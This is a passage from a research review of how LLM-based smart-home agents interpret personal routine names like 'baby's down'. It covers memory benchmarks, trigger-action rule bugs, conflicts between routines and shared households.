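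In a second study, the same 15 people described lasting rules in their own words, such as making the house feel like a cinema whenever they watched TV. IoTGPT produced correct rules in every scenario, even without stored results. SAGE failed every time in the two harder scenarios because it treated the request as a command to act now and dropped the trigger. One participant complained that a system had suddenly raised the TV volume to 100, which almost nobody would want.

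### A typical meaning and one household's meaning

*AdaHome* shows that a guess can be acceptable and still be far from what the user privately means. In one test, a larger language model judged whether responses to 30 ambiguous requests made sense. The requests included "movie night" and "the kids are asleep", which is close to "baby's down". The AdaHome assistant passed 88.9% of the time without memory of the user, and a rival, Harmony, passed 92.2%. The judge failed one "movie night" plan because turning on a light did not match the "typical environment expected", which would include the TV.

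In another test, Lim and colleagues assigned preferences to simulated users. For "movie night", one preference was to have the TV and living-room light on, and the other was to have the TV on and the light off. When a user's preference never changed, AdaHome matched it only 7.5% of the time without memory and 87.5% of the time with it.

The two tests used different requests and scoring, so 88.9% and 7.5% are only roughly comparable. The preferences were also artificial, and a stronger model than Llama 3.2-3B might well do better. But as with identical IFTTT titles, no model can recover different meanings from the same words alone. If a share *p*ᵢ of households want version *i* of "movie night", a model does best by choosing the most common version, which is right for a share max(*p*ᵢ). If households split evenly between light on and light off, the model is right for half of them, though a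 judge might approve every plan.

Exact settings are even harder to guess. *PEC-Home* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested commands that became vaguer in four steps. The first might ask for the bedroom air conditioner at 26 degrees at ten o'clock, and the last only asks the assistant to "take care of" the air conditioner. Without examples or past conversations, GPT-4o carried out 56% of the full commands correctly and about 1% of the vaguest. None of the ten models exceeded about 2% on the vaguest commands. The simulated household members were deliberately given different preferences, such as what temperature they found comfortable, so the results are weak evidence about requests for which most people want the same thing. Adding past conversations raised GPT-4o's score on the vaguest commands to 56%.

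Common sense is still useful when the user has no settled meaning in mind. One participant in Yu and colleagues' study said they would have to think hard about what "like a movie theater" meant to them, and another had no idea how to create that effect by hand. For them, a typical plan was a helpful suggestion that they could keep or change. Common sense also lets a new user get a result from the first request, without having to write a definition or build up a history.

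"Baby's down" is different because the parents already have a meaning in mind. They may still accept a wrong guess because the house is quiet. If IoTGPT then stored the guessed settings under "sleeping", it could reuse them at the parents' bedtime, or apply the parents' bedtime settings when the baby falls asleep and turn off the lights at eight o'clock while the parents are still up.

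## Why do agents fail to apply a meaning they have been told?

Suppose nobody has saved "baby's down" as a routine, but last week the mother explained it, and the agent carried out the four actions and kept a record of them. When she says the phrase tonight, the agent has to find that record among all its others (retrieval) and then plan tonight's actions from it. If either step fails, the mother may get the same reply, that the agent is glad to hear it. Researchers can tell the two failures apart by giving the model the right record and seeing what it does.

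### A robot that has done the task before

*Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, called MEMENTO. A language model directs a simulated robot that moves objects around a home. In the first stage, the user gives a complete instruction and says what it means to them. The user might ask the robot to move a cup and a dish from the kitchen table to the living room, then add, "That's my dinner setup". The agent stores the instruction and each thought, action and observation that follows. In the second stage, the home and the goal are the same, but the user asks only for the dinner setup.

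In the paper's notation, the agent infers the goal *g* from the instruction *I* alone in the first stage, and from *I* and its memories *M* in the second. Only the wording changes between the stages, so a drop in the success rate shows how badly the agent uses its memories.

The test has 438 episodes. The first stage has 201, and the second repeats them with personal references. The other 36 combine two references, as when the user asks for a favourite cup on the living-room table and then a "light breakfast setting". Of the 201 tasks, 89 refer to particular objects, such as a graduation gift from a grandmother. The other 112 refer to routines or arrangements, such as "my remote work setup", and are closer to "baby's down".

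Kwon and colleagues put distractors beside the target objects, such as a red cup next to the user's blue one, so that the agent could not succeed by picking up the only cup in sight. For each new instruction, a search retrieved the five past episodes with the most similar instructions, and the researchers swapped in the right episode if it was missing. The robot recognised and handled objects without error. With those sources of error removed, most of the fall in success should come from how the model used its memories.

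| Model | Full instructions | One memory needed | Two memories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 35.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.2% | 27.4% | 5.6% |

All of these models have been superseded, so the percentages no longer show what agents can do. The comparison between models is also biased towards GPT-4o, because the researchers dropped 31 episodes that GPT-4o failed five times in a row. But the tasks were fair. Four undergraduates tried 20 of them through a text interface, with the same five memories the agents received, and completed every one.

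Agents' success fell very little when users referred to single objects and much more when they referred to routines. The two kinds of task involved almost the same number of objects and destinations, so routines did not require more work. One likely reason for the difference is that "my favourite cup" stands for one fact, which the agent can look up and then treat like any other description, while a routine stands for several objects and places, and sometimes an order, all of which the agent has to carry from memory into its plan.

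### Common sense in place of the user's meaning

Kwon and colleagues read the agents' recorded reasoning and found that the agents often planned from common sense even when the right memory was available. In one episode, the user asked the agent to set up the candle for a cosy evening. The agent found the candle, reasoned that the TV table would be a suitable surface, and put it there. This user's routine was to put the candle on a chair first and then on a table, so the agent scored zero.

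The routine is odd, probably because GPT-4o invented the personal meanings to fit existing instructions for moving objects around, and few people would mind if a robot skipped the chair. But real routines can look just as arbitrary to an outsider. If a user's routine for when the baby is asleep includes locking the front door, an agent that plans from common sense might leave out the lock, which has no obvious connection with the baby, and add white noise in the nursery, which does.

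Agents also sometimes guess correctly. For an "afternoon refresh setup", the agent guessed a jug and a cup, which was what the user wanted. Some of the successes in the table are therefore lucky guesses, and agents used their memories somewhat less often than they succeeded.

Agents can also miss that a phrase is personal and treat it as an ordinary description or a proper name. Indirect wording made failures more common. When the researchers replaced requests that named a routine, such as "afternoon tea time routine", with remarks like "I'm about to enjoy my afternoon tea", followed by a request to set things up as usual, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 90.0% to 73.3%. That test had only 30 tasks, but "she's down" is even less direct because it doesn't ask for anything.

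### Too many memories

Every model got worse as it received more memories, from one up to twenty, and the drop was larger on routines. To test whether models were failing to find the relevant memory in a long text, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Qwen 72B the same memories and asked only which personal knowledge the instruction called for. GPT-4o answered correctly 98.3% of the time with five memories and 95.7% with twenty, yet it completed only 85.1% of the tasks with five. Liu and colleagues found the same gap with skills, which agents could pick out when asked but often did not open while working.

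Improving the search for memories gave mixed results. In a separate experiment, where the agent was not guaranteed to receive the right memory, the researchers had a language model re-rank the search results before passing on the top three or five. With three memories, re-ranking reduced the share of tasks in which GPT-4o lacked the right one from 13.9% to 2.5%, and its success rate rose from 79.5% to 84.1%. With five, the right memory was also missing less often, but the success rate fell from 82.1% to 80.6% for GPT-4o and from 70.0% to 64.1% for Qwen. The researchers suspect that re-ranking also brings in more memories that resemble the right one but aren't relevant. A household with overlapping routines has many similar memories, so the agent would see several when it needs only one.

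### Two meanings in one request

Part of the large fall on two-memory tasks arises because Kwon and colleagues compare the success rate on a combined task with the average rate on its two halves, although an agent has to get both halves right. If GPT-4o had an 85.1% chance of completing each half, and the two were independent, it would complete both 72.4% of the time, or 26 of the 36 tasks, compared with the 23 it actually completed. It also achieved nearly the same share of each goal as on single-memory tasks, 86.7% compared with 88.0%. GPT-4o therefore shows little sign of a special difficulty with combining memories when there are only two.

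Llama 70B, however, had three successes where the same calculation predicts 16. GPT-4o also fell short with three memories, completing 9 of 41 tasks where the calculation predicts about 25. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong in other ways, so combining memories may not explain the whole shortfall.

The "baby's down" and "movie night" routines could easily be active on the same evening, even if parents don't often ask for both at once. One routine mutes the living-room speaker, and the other needs it for the film.

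### Commands that shrink as the history grows

MEMENTO's users switch from a full explanation to a short reference in one step. Commands shorten gradually in PEC-Home, the test set in which GPT-4o could carry out almost none of the vaguest commands without past conversations. Shan and colleagues modelled this on the way people's terms for things get shorter with use. Each of PEC-Home's 1,780 dialogues contains four commands. The first specifies a room, a device, an operation and its settings, and later ones leave out some of these. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in households with three members who like different settings. In the last column, GPT-4o had three past exchanges retrieved by a search.

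| Level | What the command leaves out | No history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 56.0% | 93.1% |
| 2 | The room | 5.1% | 92.7% |
| 3 | The operation and settings as well | 1.0% | 76.1% |
| 4 | Everything except the device | 1.3% | 55.7% |

Format explains most of the improvement at level 1, since a complete command shouldn't need any history. On a second set of dialogues, one worked example for each level raised GPT-4o's accuracy on complete commands from 53% to 93%. History does help at level 2. The model can recover a missing room almost perfectly, but it is much less reliable at recovering the action and its settings. In the second set, where each user's preference also depended on conditions in the home, accuracy at level 4 was lower again, at 50.7%.

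Shan and colleagues examined 100 errors by a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, that had access to earlier exchanges. In 38 of them, the model ignored this history. In one case, an earlier exchange set the air conditioner to come on at 07:13, but the model chose 07:00, a more usual time. Another 39 errors involved a missing or wrong room. Unlike MEMENTO, this test doesn't guarantee that the search finds the right exchange, so some of these errors may be retrieval failures.

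The researchers also gave a memory of past commands to a version of Sasha, the assistant that checks whether a home has a relevant device. Running on the same small model, it got 55% of complete commands right, 23% at level 2, 37% at level 3 and 43% at level 4. It did worse at level 2, where commands lacked only the room, than on the much vaguer commands at levels 3 and 4. The researchers attribute this to Sasha failing to decide when to consult its memory. A command that names a device and a temperature looks complete, so it doesn't prompt the agent to look anything up, whereas an obviously vague one does. "Baby's down" carries a similar risk because it's a complete English sentence with an ordinary meaning.

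GPT-4o wrote the commands from device operations and fictional users. Three researchers checked 200 of the dialogues and judged that 94.5% of the commands met the standard for their level. This confirms that the commands left out the right parts, but it is weaker evidence that people would talk this way. A level-4 command such as "you know the air conditioner, right?" names a device but gives no hint of the occasion. Brennan and Clark's pairs also shortened their descriptions, but they ended with a label that both people recognised. A family would more likely settle on "bedtime air", which identifies one past arrangement. Level-4 commands are therefore probably harder to interpret than real personal names, if the agent has a record of what the names mean.

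### Remembering a fact and acting on it

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested newer models, though not on routines. They put 1,000 preferences of 50 fictional users into long conversation histories, and then gave each system two separate tests on every preference. The Know test asks directly, for example, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The Act test describes a situation in which the preference matters without mentioning it, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy. From the results they calculate a utilization rate:

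> utilization rate = preferences both recalled and acted on ÷ all preferences recalled

When users had stated their preferences openly, GPT-4o recalled 99.0% of them but acted on only 37.9% of those it recalled. Gemini 3.1 Flash recalled 99.5% and acted on 71.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which had the best rate overall, acted on about two-thirds of the preferences it recalled. Stronger models have come out since, but these results show that the gap persisted in models newer than GPT-4o.

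Whether an agent remembers information also depends on how the user conveys it. Gemini recalled only 56.1% of preferences that came up incidentally, as when a user wanted help with an email that mentioned frequent sneezing and a plan to meet at a tea house instead of the park. It recalled 80.9% of preferences that the user never stated but the whole conversation suggested. An agent will probably remember what "baby's down" means if the mother explains it directly, but it may not if the explanation appears only in a message to the babysitter that she asked the agent to polish.

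Scores on the Act test depend on another language model, GPT-5, which judged whether a response took the preference into account better than one written without any memory. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of human raters. A failed test is not always a harmful answer, since a picnic in a park might suit somebody with mild hay fever. The more important difference for personal names is that the Act test never mentions the preference, while a parent who says "baby's down" gives the agent the exact words under which it stored the meaning. The test is a better model for unstated constraints and for facts explained on another occasion, such as the parents' use of the living-room speaker for the baby monitor. The systems had their lowest utilization rates on health and emotional matters, where a mistake could do the most damage.

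### What to store, and in what form

Kwon and colleagues tested agents on 30 tasks, giving them a full record of each past task, a summary of what the agent did, or only the user's original words. GPT-4o succeeded on 83.3% of the tasks with either the full record or the summary, but on only 50.0% with the user's words alone. Llama 8B succeeded on 63.3% with the full record and 43.3% with summaries. The user's words had contained all the necessary information, so the record of the actions must have helped by showing the agent how to carry them out. If the parents explain "baby's down" without having the agent run the routine, the agent may be less likely to get it right later.

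Record quality mattered most for weak models. When Llama 8B received clean records of successful runs instead of its own records, its success rate on one-memory tasks rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. GPT-4o didn't improve. A small model that runs on a home device might therefore benefit from records written by a stronger model.

The researchers propose adding a user-profile memory to the episodic memory. It is a graph with three levels. The top level holds the users, the second holds each user's pieces of personal knowledge, each with a name and a description, and the third holds the actions, objects and locations involved. Further links record the order of the actions. "Baby's down" would be one piece of knowledge under each parent, linked to muting the speaker, dimming the hall light and so on. The description can also include the reason for a routine, which a trigger-action rule has no place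 for. In one example, a user keeps a toy vehicle on the couch "so it's easy to find".

When the user gives a new instruction, a language model extracts any personal knowledge from it and searches the graph for similar entries. It then decides whether to add a new entry or replace an old one. When the user later refers to that knowledge, the agent finds the entry, follows its links and writes a short plain-language description of the result. The model reads this description alongside the usual past episodes.

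Kwon and colleagues report "substantial improvements" on both one-memory and two-memory tasks but show their size only in a chart. The model was guaranteed the right episodes with or without the graph, so the improvement must come from giving it the same knowledge in a form that is easier to use. The graph has trouble with synonyms. It handled all the reworded names correctly in a small check, but it created duplicates for 5 of 20 references to objects and places, such as a "mouse mat" alongside the existing "mouse pad". In a home, it might record one light as two devices, "hall light" and "landing lamp", and a correction to one would not apply to the other.

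Feng and colleagues found larger differences between designs when they ran 12 memory systems on one model, GPT-4o-mini. Given the whole conversation history and no memory system, the model acted on 16.3% of the preferences it recalled. Mem0, which extracts short separate facts from conversations, raised this to 54.6%. Zep, which builds a graph that tracks changes over time, reached only about 17% and recalled much less, so organising memory as a graph is not enough by itself.

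Many tests of memory would not show whether an agent applies a meaning after finding it. *Beyond Training* (2025) describes a profile graph that agents can search in less than half a millisecond, even with 100,000 entries, so looking up a name need not delay a command to the lights. The paper's test gives the agent 500 past tasks and then ambiguous new ones, but it scores how much of the right profile information the search returns. According to the survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), most tests in the field still measure recall in long conversations.

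### Which step to repair

A correct answer to a direct question doesn't prove that the model had the same information when it acted. A question about allergies brings up an earlier conversation about them, but a request to plan a picnic may not. Feng and colleagues therefore took all 722 cases in which Mem0 had recalled a preference but failed to act on it, and repeated the Act test, this time supplying the original passage of conversation. If the model still failed, they supplied the preference itself in a plain sentence.

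In 30.7% of cases, the passage was enough, so the search had failed. In another 53.0%, the model needed a plain sentence stating the preference because it could not extract it from the passage. In the remaining 16.2%, it failed even with that sentence. Search failures were most common, at 48.7%, for preferences that users had expressed openly. These results all come from GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger model would probably extract more from a passage.

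For the name "baby's down", retrieval is probably the smaller problem. The request uses the same words as the record, and the search in MEMENTO found the right episode in its top five 96.5% of the time without help. An exception that the father mentioned on another night, such as leaving the speaker on when it is carrying the monitor's audio, is harder to find because it may share no words with the name. The agent could link the exception to the routine when the father first mentions it, as the profile graph links knowledge to actions, instead of relying on a search months later.

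If the model tends to misread old conversations, the agent can rewrite the parents' explanation as a plain statement when they give it, and ask them to confirm the wording. The remaining failures are the hardest to fix with a better memory, because the model has the right information but still plans something else. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats profiles, memory, planning and action execution as separate capabilities, and notes that most methods cover only some of them. An agent could compare its plan with the stored meaning before acting, and notice that it has added white noise and left out the lock.

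For a routine with fixed steps, the agent could also skip planning. After the first successful evening, it could offer to save the four actions under "baby's down", and from then on it would only have to recognise the name and make one call. This would prevent the agent from using common sense to replace the lock with white noise, but it would also repeat any mistake in the saved actions every night until somebody noticed. None of these studies tested this approach, and it wouldn't suit a request that changes each time.

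## When do the stored actions differ from what their author meant?

An agent can recognise "baby's down", run all four saved actions exactly, and still produce a result the parents didn't want. Sometimes the cause is a slip, such as the father picking the kitchen speaker instead of the living-room one. The parents may also have misjudged what their rule would do, another routine may change the same devices later in the evening, or the home may have changed since they saved the routine.

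### Events, states and actions that last

The trigger of a rule can be an event, which happens at one moment, or a state, which holds for some time. "The door opens" describes an event, and "the door is open" describes a state. Actions also differ in how long they last. Sending a message takes a moment, but turning on a light leaves it on until somebody or something turns it off. Each combination can surprise the person who wrote the rule:

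| Trigger | Action | Example | Possible surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Instant | When the door opens, send a message | Ten trips to the car produce ten messages |
| Event | Lasting | When the door opens, turn on the hall light | Nothing turns the light off |
| State | Instant | While the door is open, send a message | The system sends another message each time it checks the door |
| State | Lasting | While the door is open, keep the hall light on | The light comes back on after someone switches it off by hand |

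A parent who says "Baby's down" at eight o'clock means that the child is asleep. Saying the phrase takes only a moment, but the parents want the settings it triggers to last as long as she sleeps.

Huang and Cakmak drew this distinction between events and states in 2015. They suggested letting people program with states as well as events, but warned that users might find the difference hard to understand, according to *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022). *Making the Intelligent Home Smart* reports that, in Huang and Cakmak's two studies, a rule's behaviour could differ significantly from what its creator expected.

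*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues, 2019) identifies ten kinds of bug, which involve the order in which rules run, their timing, or users' mistaken expectations. One example is a rule that orders a pizza when the user comes within a mile of a pizza shop. If the system treats being nearby as a state and checks it repeatedly, it orders many pizzas. In an online study, 153 people read a series of rules, half of which contained bugs, and predicted what would happen. For most of the ten kinds, people found it harder to predict a rule's behaviour when it contained the bug. The participants were reading other people's rules, so the study doesn't show how often people write such bugs, but it suggests that they would miss many of them when checking their own rules.

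Different wording may help people predict what rules will do. Zancanaro and colleagues gave 30 students with no programming experience six scenarios, each with rules that were supposed to produce a certain result. The students predicted the outcome correctly 79% of the time when the rules used "when" for events and "while" for states, and 64% of the time when the rules used "if" for both. Reading that the system keeps rechecking its rules also seemed to help students spot bugs. With "if" rules, 7 of the 15 students who had read this explanation got the buggy scenario right, compared with 2 of the 15 who hadn't.

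A newer study of 85 non-programmers, *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, casts some doubt on the choice of words. People preferred "when" for events and "while" for states, but "when" may be no better than "if" at helping them distinguish events from states. This is plausible because "when the baby's asleep" can mean the moment she falls asleep or the whole time she sleeps.

Another approach is to restrict what users can choose. *SENSATION* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2021) presents a rule editor that offers only events in one part of the form and only states in another. In a test with 38 students, one task was to write a rule that would keep rain from coming in through the windows if it started raining while they were away. Scores averaged 0.70 out of 2 with the new editor and 0.34 with an existing one, so the new form helped, but many students still got the rule wrong.

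### A light that comes on at sunset

Google gives the example of a Household Routine that turns on the porch light and reads out the weather every day at sunset. The example doesn't include an action to turn the light off. If a family saves only the lighting part, the light stays on through the next day, and at sunset the routine turns on a light that is already on. Every run succeeds, so the system has no error to report. If someone switches the light off by hand each morning, the family may never notice that the routine is incomplete.

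The family could have had several purposes in mind, and each would need a different second rule:

| Purpose | Missing rule | At 11 pm | At 3 am |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people find the door as they come home | Turn off when the last person is in | Off if everyone is home | Off if everyone is home |
| Make the house look occupied in the evening | Turn off at 11:30 pm | On | Off |
| Light the steps all night | Turn off at sunrise | On | On |

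The stored action is the same in all three cases, so an agent can't infer from it which ending the family wanted. Rewriting the rule as "keep the light on while it's dark" would add an ending, but it would be right only for the third purpose. People in PUMICE's study similarly left out "else" cases, describing only the part of the task they were thinking about.

People who notice a fault like this often can't fix it. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs*, gave 30 people five sets of nearly correct rules in a simulated house and asked them to find and repair the errors. Ten of them worked without special tools. On four of the five tasks, at most two of those ten fixed the rules completely. Five did so on the remaining task, which only required changing a time.

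In 21 of their 50 sessions, these unaided participants misunderstood the parts of a rule, and none of those sessions ended in a fully correct repair. Several thought "if brightness goes below level 3" applied while the room was dark, but the rule ran only at the moment the brightness dropped. Others added "while the clock is 10pm" to a rule to make it run at ten as well, but this stopped it from running at almost any other time. One person thought a rule to arm the alarm "while the gate is closed" would also close the gate.

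Some participants tried to cancel one rule by adding its opposite. They had a blind that opened when the light level fell, so they added a rule to close it at 10 pm, but the first rule could still open it at 10:30. The porch light could have the same problem. If the family adds "turn off at 11 pm" and also has a rule that turns on the light in response to motion, a cat that walks past at 11:20 will trigger the light, which will then stay on until 11 pm the next day.

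Programming experience helped overall, but it had a drawback. Seven of the ten gave up on a task about closing a garage door because they were determined to use a loop, which the system didn't support, and six of those seven had programmed before. The solution was a single rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting something.

### Two routines, one device

A rule that is correct by itself can also fail when combined with another, a problem software engineers call feature interaction. In *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!*, Yarosh describes a study she ran with Pamela Zave of AT&T Labs on a smart door lock. The lock had four features, some favouring security and others convenience, and three rules that determined which took priority. Participants predicted whether the door would be locked in various situations, and nobody got every answer right.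 In one situation, they had driven home five minutes earlier and were still carrying in the shopping, and 87% answered wrongly.

People tended to assume that an automated lock would err on the side of staying locked, even when an unlocked door would be more convenient. This finding is about what people predicted, so it doesn't by itself show that an agent should lock the door whenever it is unsure. Someone carrying groceries may expect the door to be locked but want it unlocked.

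Zaidi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A User-Centric Evaluation of Smart Home Resolution Approaches for Conflicts Between Routines*, asked people directly which outcomes they would like. They first worked out how a system could respond when a second routine uses a device that an earlier one is still controlling. To see how much the choice matters, suppose "baby's down" is meant to hold the heating at 20°C until the baby wakes. At ten o'clock, a "night" routine lowers it to 16°C and locks the back door. Five of the ten strategies in the survey would have these effects:

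| Strategy | What the system does | Heating after ten | Back door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | Runs every command on schedule | 16°C | Locked |
| Cancel | Drops the second routine | 20°C | Not locked |
| Ignore | Drops only the second routine's commands to the shared device | 20°C | Locked |
| Delay | Starts the second routine when the first ends | 20°C until she wakes, then 16°C | Not locked until she wakes |
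| Resume | Runs the second routine, then restores the first one's setting | Briefly 16°C, then 20°C | Locked |

Here "ignore" works best, but it would be dangerous if the second routine were a fire alarm that unlocks the front door, because "Baby's down" has locked that door and the system would drop the unlock command. Zaidi and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which the door unlocks at 8:59 because of smoke and a bedtime routine locks it again at 9:00, just as someone is trying to get out.

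All the strategies except "execute" also require the system to track that "baby's down" is still in progress. But the routine the parents saved ends once it has sent its four commands, seconds after eight o'clock. The system would detect no conflict at ten and lower the heating.

The survey drew 197 responses from current and prospective owners of smart-home devices, but the researchers discarded 81, mostly because people gave inconsistent details about themselves. The remaining 116 people each considered four of 20 scenarios and rated the possible outcomes from 1 to 5. On average, they gave the highest ratings to outcomes in which the new routine replaced all or part of the old one, and the lowest to those in which the new routine was cancelled. However, the differences were small, and no strategy was reliably best.

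The ratings depended on the situation. In one scenario involving the front door, people much preferred a strategy that restored the first routine's settings afterwards to one that overrode them. In another scenario, the preference was reversed. But a statistical model that included both strategy and scenario explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings. Some of the rest may reflect careless answers, since many survey responses were unusable, but personal differences probably matter too.

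Thirty-seven people explained their ratings, and their comments give some idea of those differences. About half of the comments concerned comfort, and others mentioned keeping to a schedule, work, safety or saving energy. In the scenarios about the front door, nearly everyone who commented mentioned safety. But two participants who both cared about their daily schedule gave nearly opposite ratings to the same outcomes because their schedules were different. An agent that has learned that a parent values routine would therefore still need to learn what the routine is.

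### One name, two people

Zaidi and colleagues asked people to imagine living alone, but in a shared home, the mother may use "movie night" to mean dim lamps while the father uses it to mean silenced phones. Whichever version the assistant runs, it will carry out the stored actions correctly but disappoint someone. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), a study of how connected devices affect relationships, traces some household tensions to unclear documentation, which leaves people with contradictory ideas of how a device behaves and how to use it.

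A system can avoid the problem by allowing only one routine per name. On a Google forum, thisisausername (2023) reported that Google Home would not save a second routine under an existing name. This prevents the assistant from confusing two records, but the father then has to pick another name or change the mother's routine, and he may still say "movie night" out of habit.

Each parent could in principle give "movie night" their own meaning by creating a Personal Routine, which Google reserves for its creator. But IGP (2023), another forum user, found that a relative could start one of IGP's personal routines by voice, though the relative couldn't see or edit it. A Google support agent confirmed that this could happen with routines that don't use private data. Unless Google has changed this since, the father could say "movie night" and start the mother's version without being able to see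 what actions it contains.

Similarly, only people with administrator access can edit Household Routines. A babysitter who notices that "baby's down" mutes the wrong speaker can't correct the routine and has to tell a parent.

Barricelli and Fogli (2023), in *Routine Creation in Multi-User Contexts*, tried to catch disagreements when people create routines. Their system runs on Alexa and checks each new routine against the existing ones. If two routines would affect the same device or the same condition, such as noise, at overlapping times, it decides between them in three steps:

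1. Each person has ranked nine motives, such as rest, study and entertainment, and gives a motive for each routine. The routine whose motive its author ranked higher wins.
2. If the ranks are equal, the older author's routine wins, based on four broad age groups.
3. If the authors are in the same age group, the earlier routine wins.

If the mother's routine is for rest, which she ranks first, and the father's is for entertainment, which he ranks third, the system favors hers. It deletes his and notifies him if hers is the newer routine, or asks him to change his before saving it if his is newer. The ranking lets a student who needs a lamp for studying take priority over an older relative who wants to relax in front of the TV. But what one person ranks first doesn't necessarily matter more than what another ranks third. The baby also has no list, so the system considers her sleep only if a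 parent gives it as a motive.

Many actions have no stated end, so Barricelli and Fogli suggest assuming a typical duration for each type, such as half an hour for music. If another routine would use the same device within that time, the system warns the user of a possible conflict and lets them decide. In a trial, a family of three and a group of four housemates completed all the tasks and liked the approach, but these two groups were too few to show whether the system reduced arguments at home.

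The method covers only routines that run at scheduled times. "Baby's down" and "movie night" start when somebody says their names, so the system can't predict whether they will overlap. But it could detect that both use the living-room speaker and, when the parents save the second routine, ask them what should happen if both are active.

### When the home changes

A routine that was right when the parents saved it can be wrong a year later, even if nobody has changed it. Suppose they fit a new lock to the front door and move the old one to the garden shed. If "baby's down" still refers to the old lock, the routine will lock the shed every night instead of the front door, and correctly report that the lock is closed.

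New residents can have the same effect. If the grandmother moves in and listens to the radio in the living room, muting the speaker at eight disrupts her evening. She may also come home after eight to a locked door. Zaidi and colleagues note that people already struggle to write good routines when their home is changing. *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants* (Chiang, Chou and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research that treats the arrival and departure of residents as crucial to smart-home design.

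The routine's purpose can also go out of date. When the daughter is four, she may want the hall light brighter, and the parents may no longer use a monitor. The family could keep saying "baby's down" as a joke long after most of its actions have stopped making sense. A system could check automatically for missing or renamed devices, but it would have to learn from the family that their needs had changed.

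### Running the routine literally or repairing it

One response to all these problems is to run the stored actions exactly as the author saved them. The parents can then test the routine once and rely on it, and if something goes wrong, they can look up the cause. The other response is to let the agent adjust the actions to fit the routine's apparent purpose, for example by muting the living-room speaker when the father selected the kitchen one by mistake.

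In most houses, the kitchen speaker would be a strange choice for a routine about a sleeping child, but if the nursery is directly above the kitchen, the father may have chosen it on purpose. The saved record looks the same in both homes, so an agent that corrects the mistake in one would override a deliberate choice in the other. People sometimes want rules that look wrong. In a survey of 447 people about tools for checking trigger-action rules, participants didn't always object to the patterns the tools flagged as problems.

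But literal rules can be less predictable than they seem. Yarosh's lock followed fixed rules, and people still couldn't predict it. A literal routine is predictable only to someone who understands it correctly, and most of Zhang and colleagues' unaided participants didn't. A routine that an agent silently adjusts would probably be even harder to predict, because its behaviour could change from one night to the next.

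Some evidence suggests that people tolerate unrequested actions. Chiang and colleagues asked 20 people to act out scenes in a mock living room where a system appeared to predict what they wanted and turned on lights, fans, air conditioners and TVs, sometimes wrongly. Participants generally accepted a wrong action if it seemed reasonable or useful, but several disliked actions that came without notice. They hadn't given the system any instructions, and they might have been less forgiving if it had unlocked a door or changed a routine they had written.

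A compromise is to run the saved version while suggesting a permanent change that the author can accept or reject. *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents a tool that points out possible problems in a set of rules and simulates them step by step. In an exploratory study, it helped 15 people find and understand problems that are hard to discover on existing platforms. The tool leaves the repair to the user, a task that Zhang and colleagues' unaided participants found difficult.

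Zhang and colleagues therefore tested two tools that write the repair as well. With the first, the user marks on a timeline when a device did something wrong or failed to act. With the second, the system infers those times from manual corrections, such as a resident closing a blind just after it opened automatically. Both tools then search for rule changes that would have prevented the errors and let the user choose among them. People using the tools still misunderstood rules, but they were more likely to repair them correctly anyway. Among sessions in which participants misread the parts of a rule, 14 of 23 ended in a fully correct repair with the first tool, 12 of 20 with the second, and none of 21 without a tool.

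People can also make mistakes when they review a repair. They misread the proposed rules in 28 of 50 sessions with the first tool and 18 of 50 with the second, probably because they hadn't written those rules themselves. Without a tool, they misread rules in only one session. In 10 of the 100 sessions with tools, participants rejected every correct repair. One woman thought a change would make a blind open more often, so she rejected it, although it would have stopped the blind from opening at the wrong time.

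The second tool is more convenient because users don't have to search through a timeline. Sessions with it took about six minutes on average instead of eleven. It could also help with outdated routines. If the grandmother unmutes the living-room speaker every evening, the agent could reasonably suggest leaving it on. But the tool gave no clear advantage on the two tasks in which the residents were asleep or away when the error happened, because nobody was there to correct the error.

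Many faults in "baby's down" would happen when the parents may not notice them. If the heating drops to 16°C at ten, for example, both parents may be asleep, so the log will contain no correction. The agent could point out the drop the next morning. The parents would then have to say whether it was a mistake or they had wanted a cooler house overnight, unless they had already stated a minimum temperature, which a tool called AutoTap would let them do.

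## How can a routine's unstated constraints be recovered?

Parents who have never thought about a minimum temperature can't state one, so an agent that waits for instructions will keep breaking such constraints. It may be able to infer some of them from the home, what people do there, and the changes they make afterwards. Tests from 2026 suggest that agents often don't look, even when a single query would reveal what they need.

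### How often agents miss what users leave out

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter tested 16 models on 205 scenarios set on a simulated iPhone. They drew on a library of 303 actions from Shortcuts, Apple's app for automating tasks. Each scenario has a simple request, a few apps or settings that the agent can inspect and change, and a list of requirements, some of which the user never mentions. Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone, following written rules that the agent can't see.

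The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the scenarios and an average of 72.7% of the requirements per scenario. GPT-5 met every requirement in 44.9% of the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro in 38.5%. More reasoning time made little difference, changing the share of scenarios in which every requirement was met by between −3.4 and +1.5 percentage points across six models.

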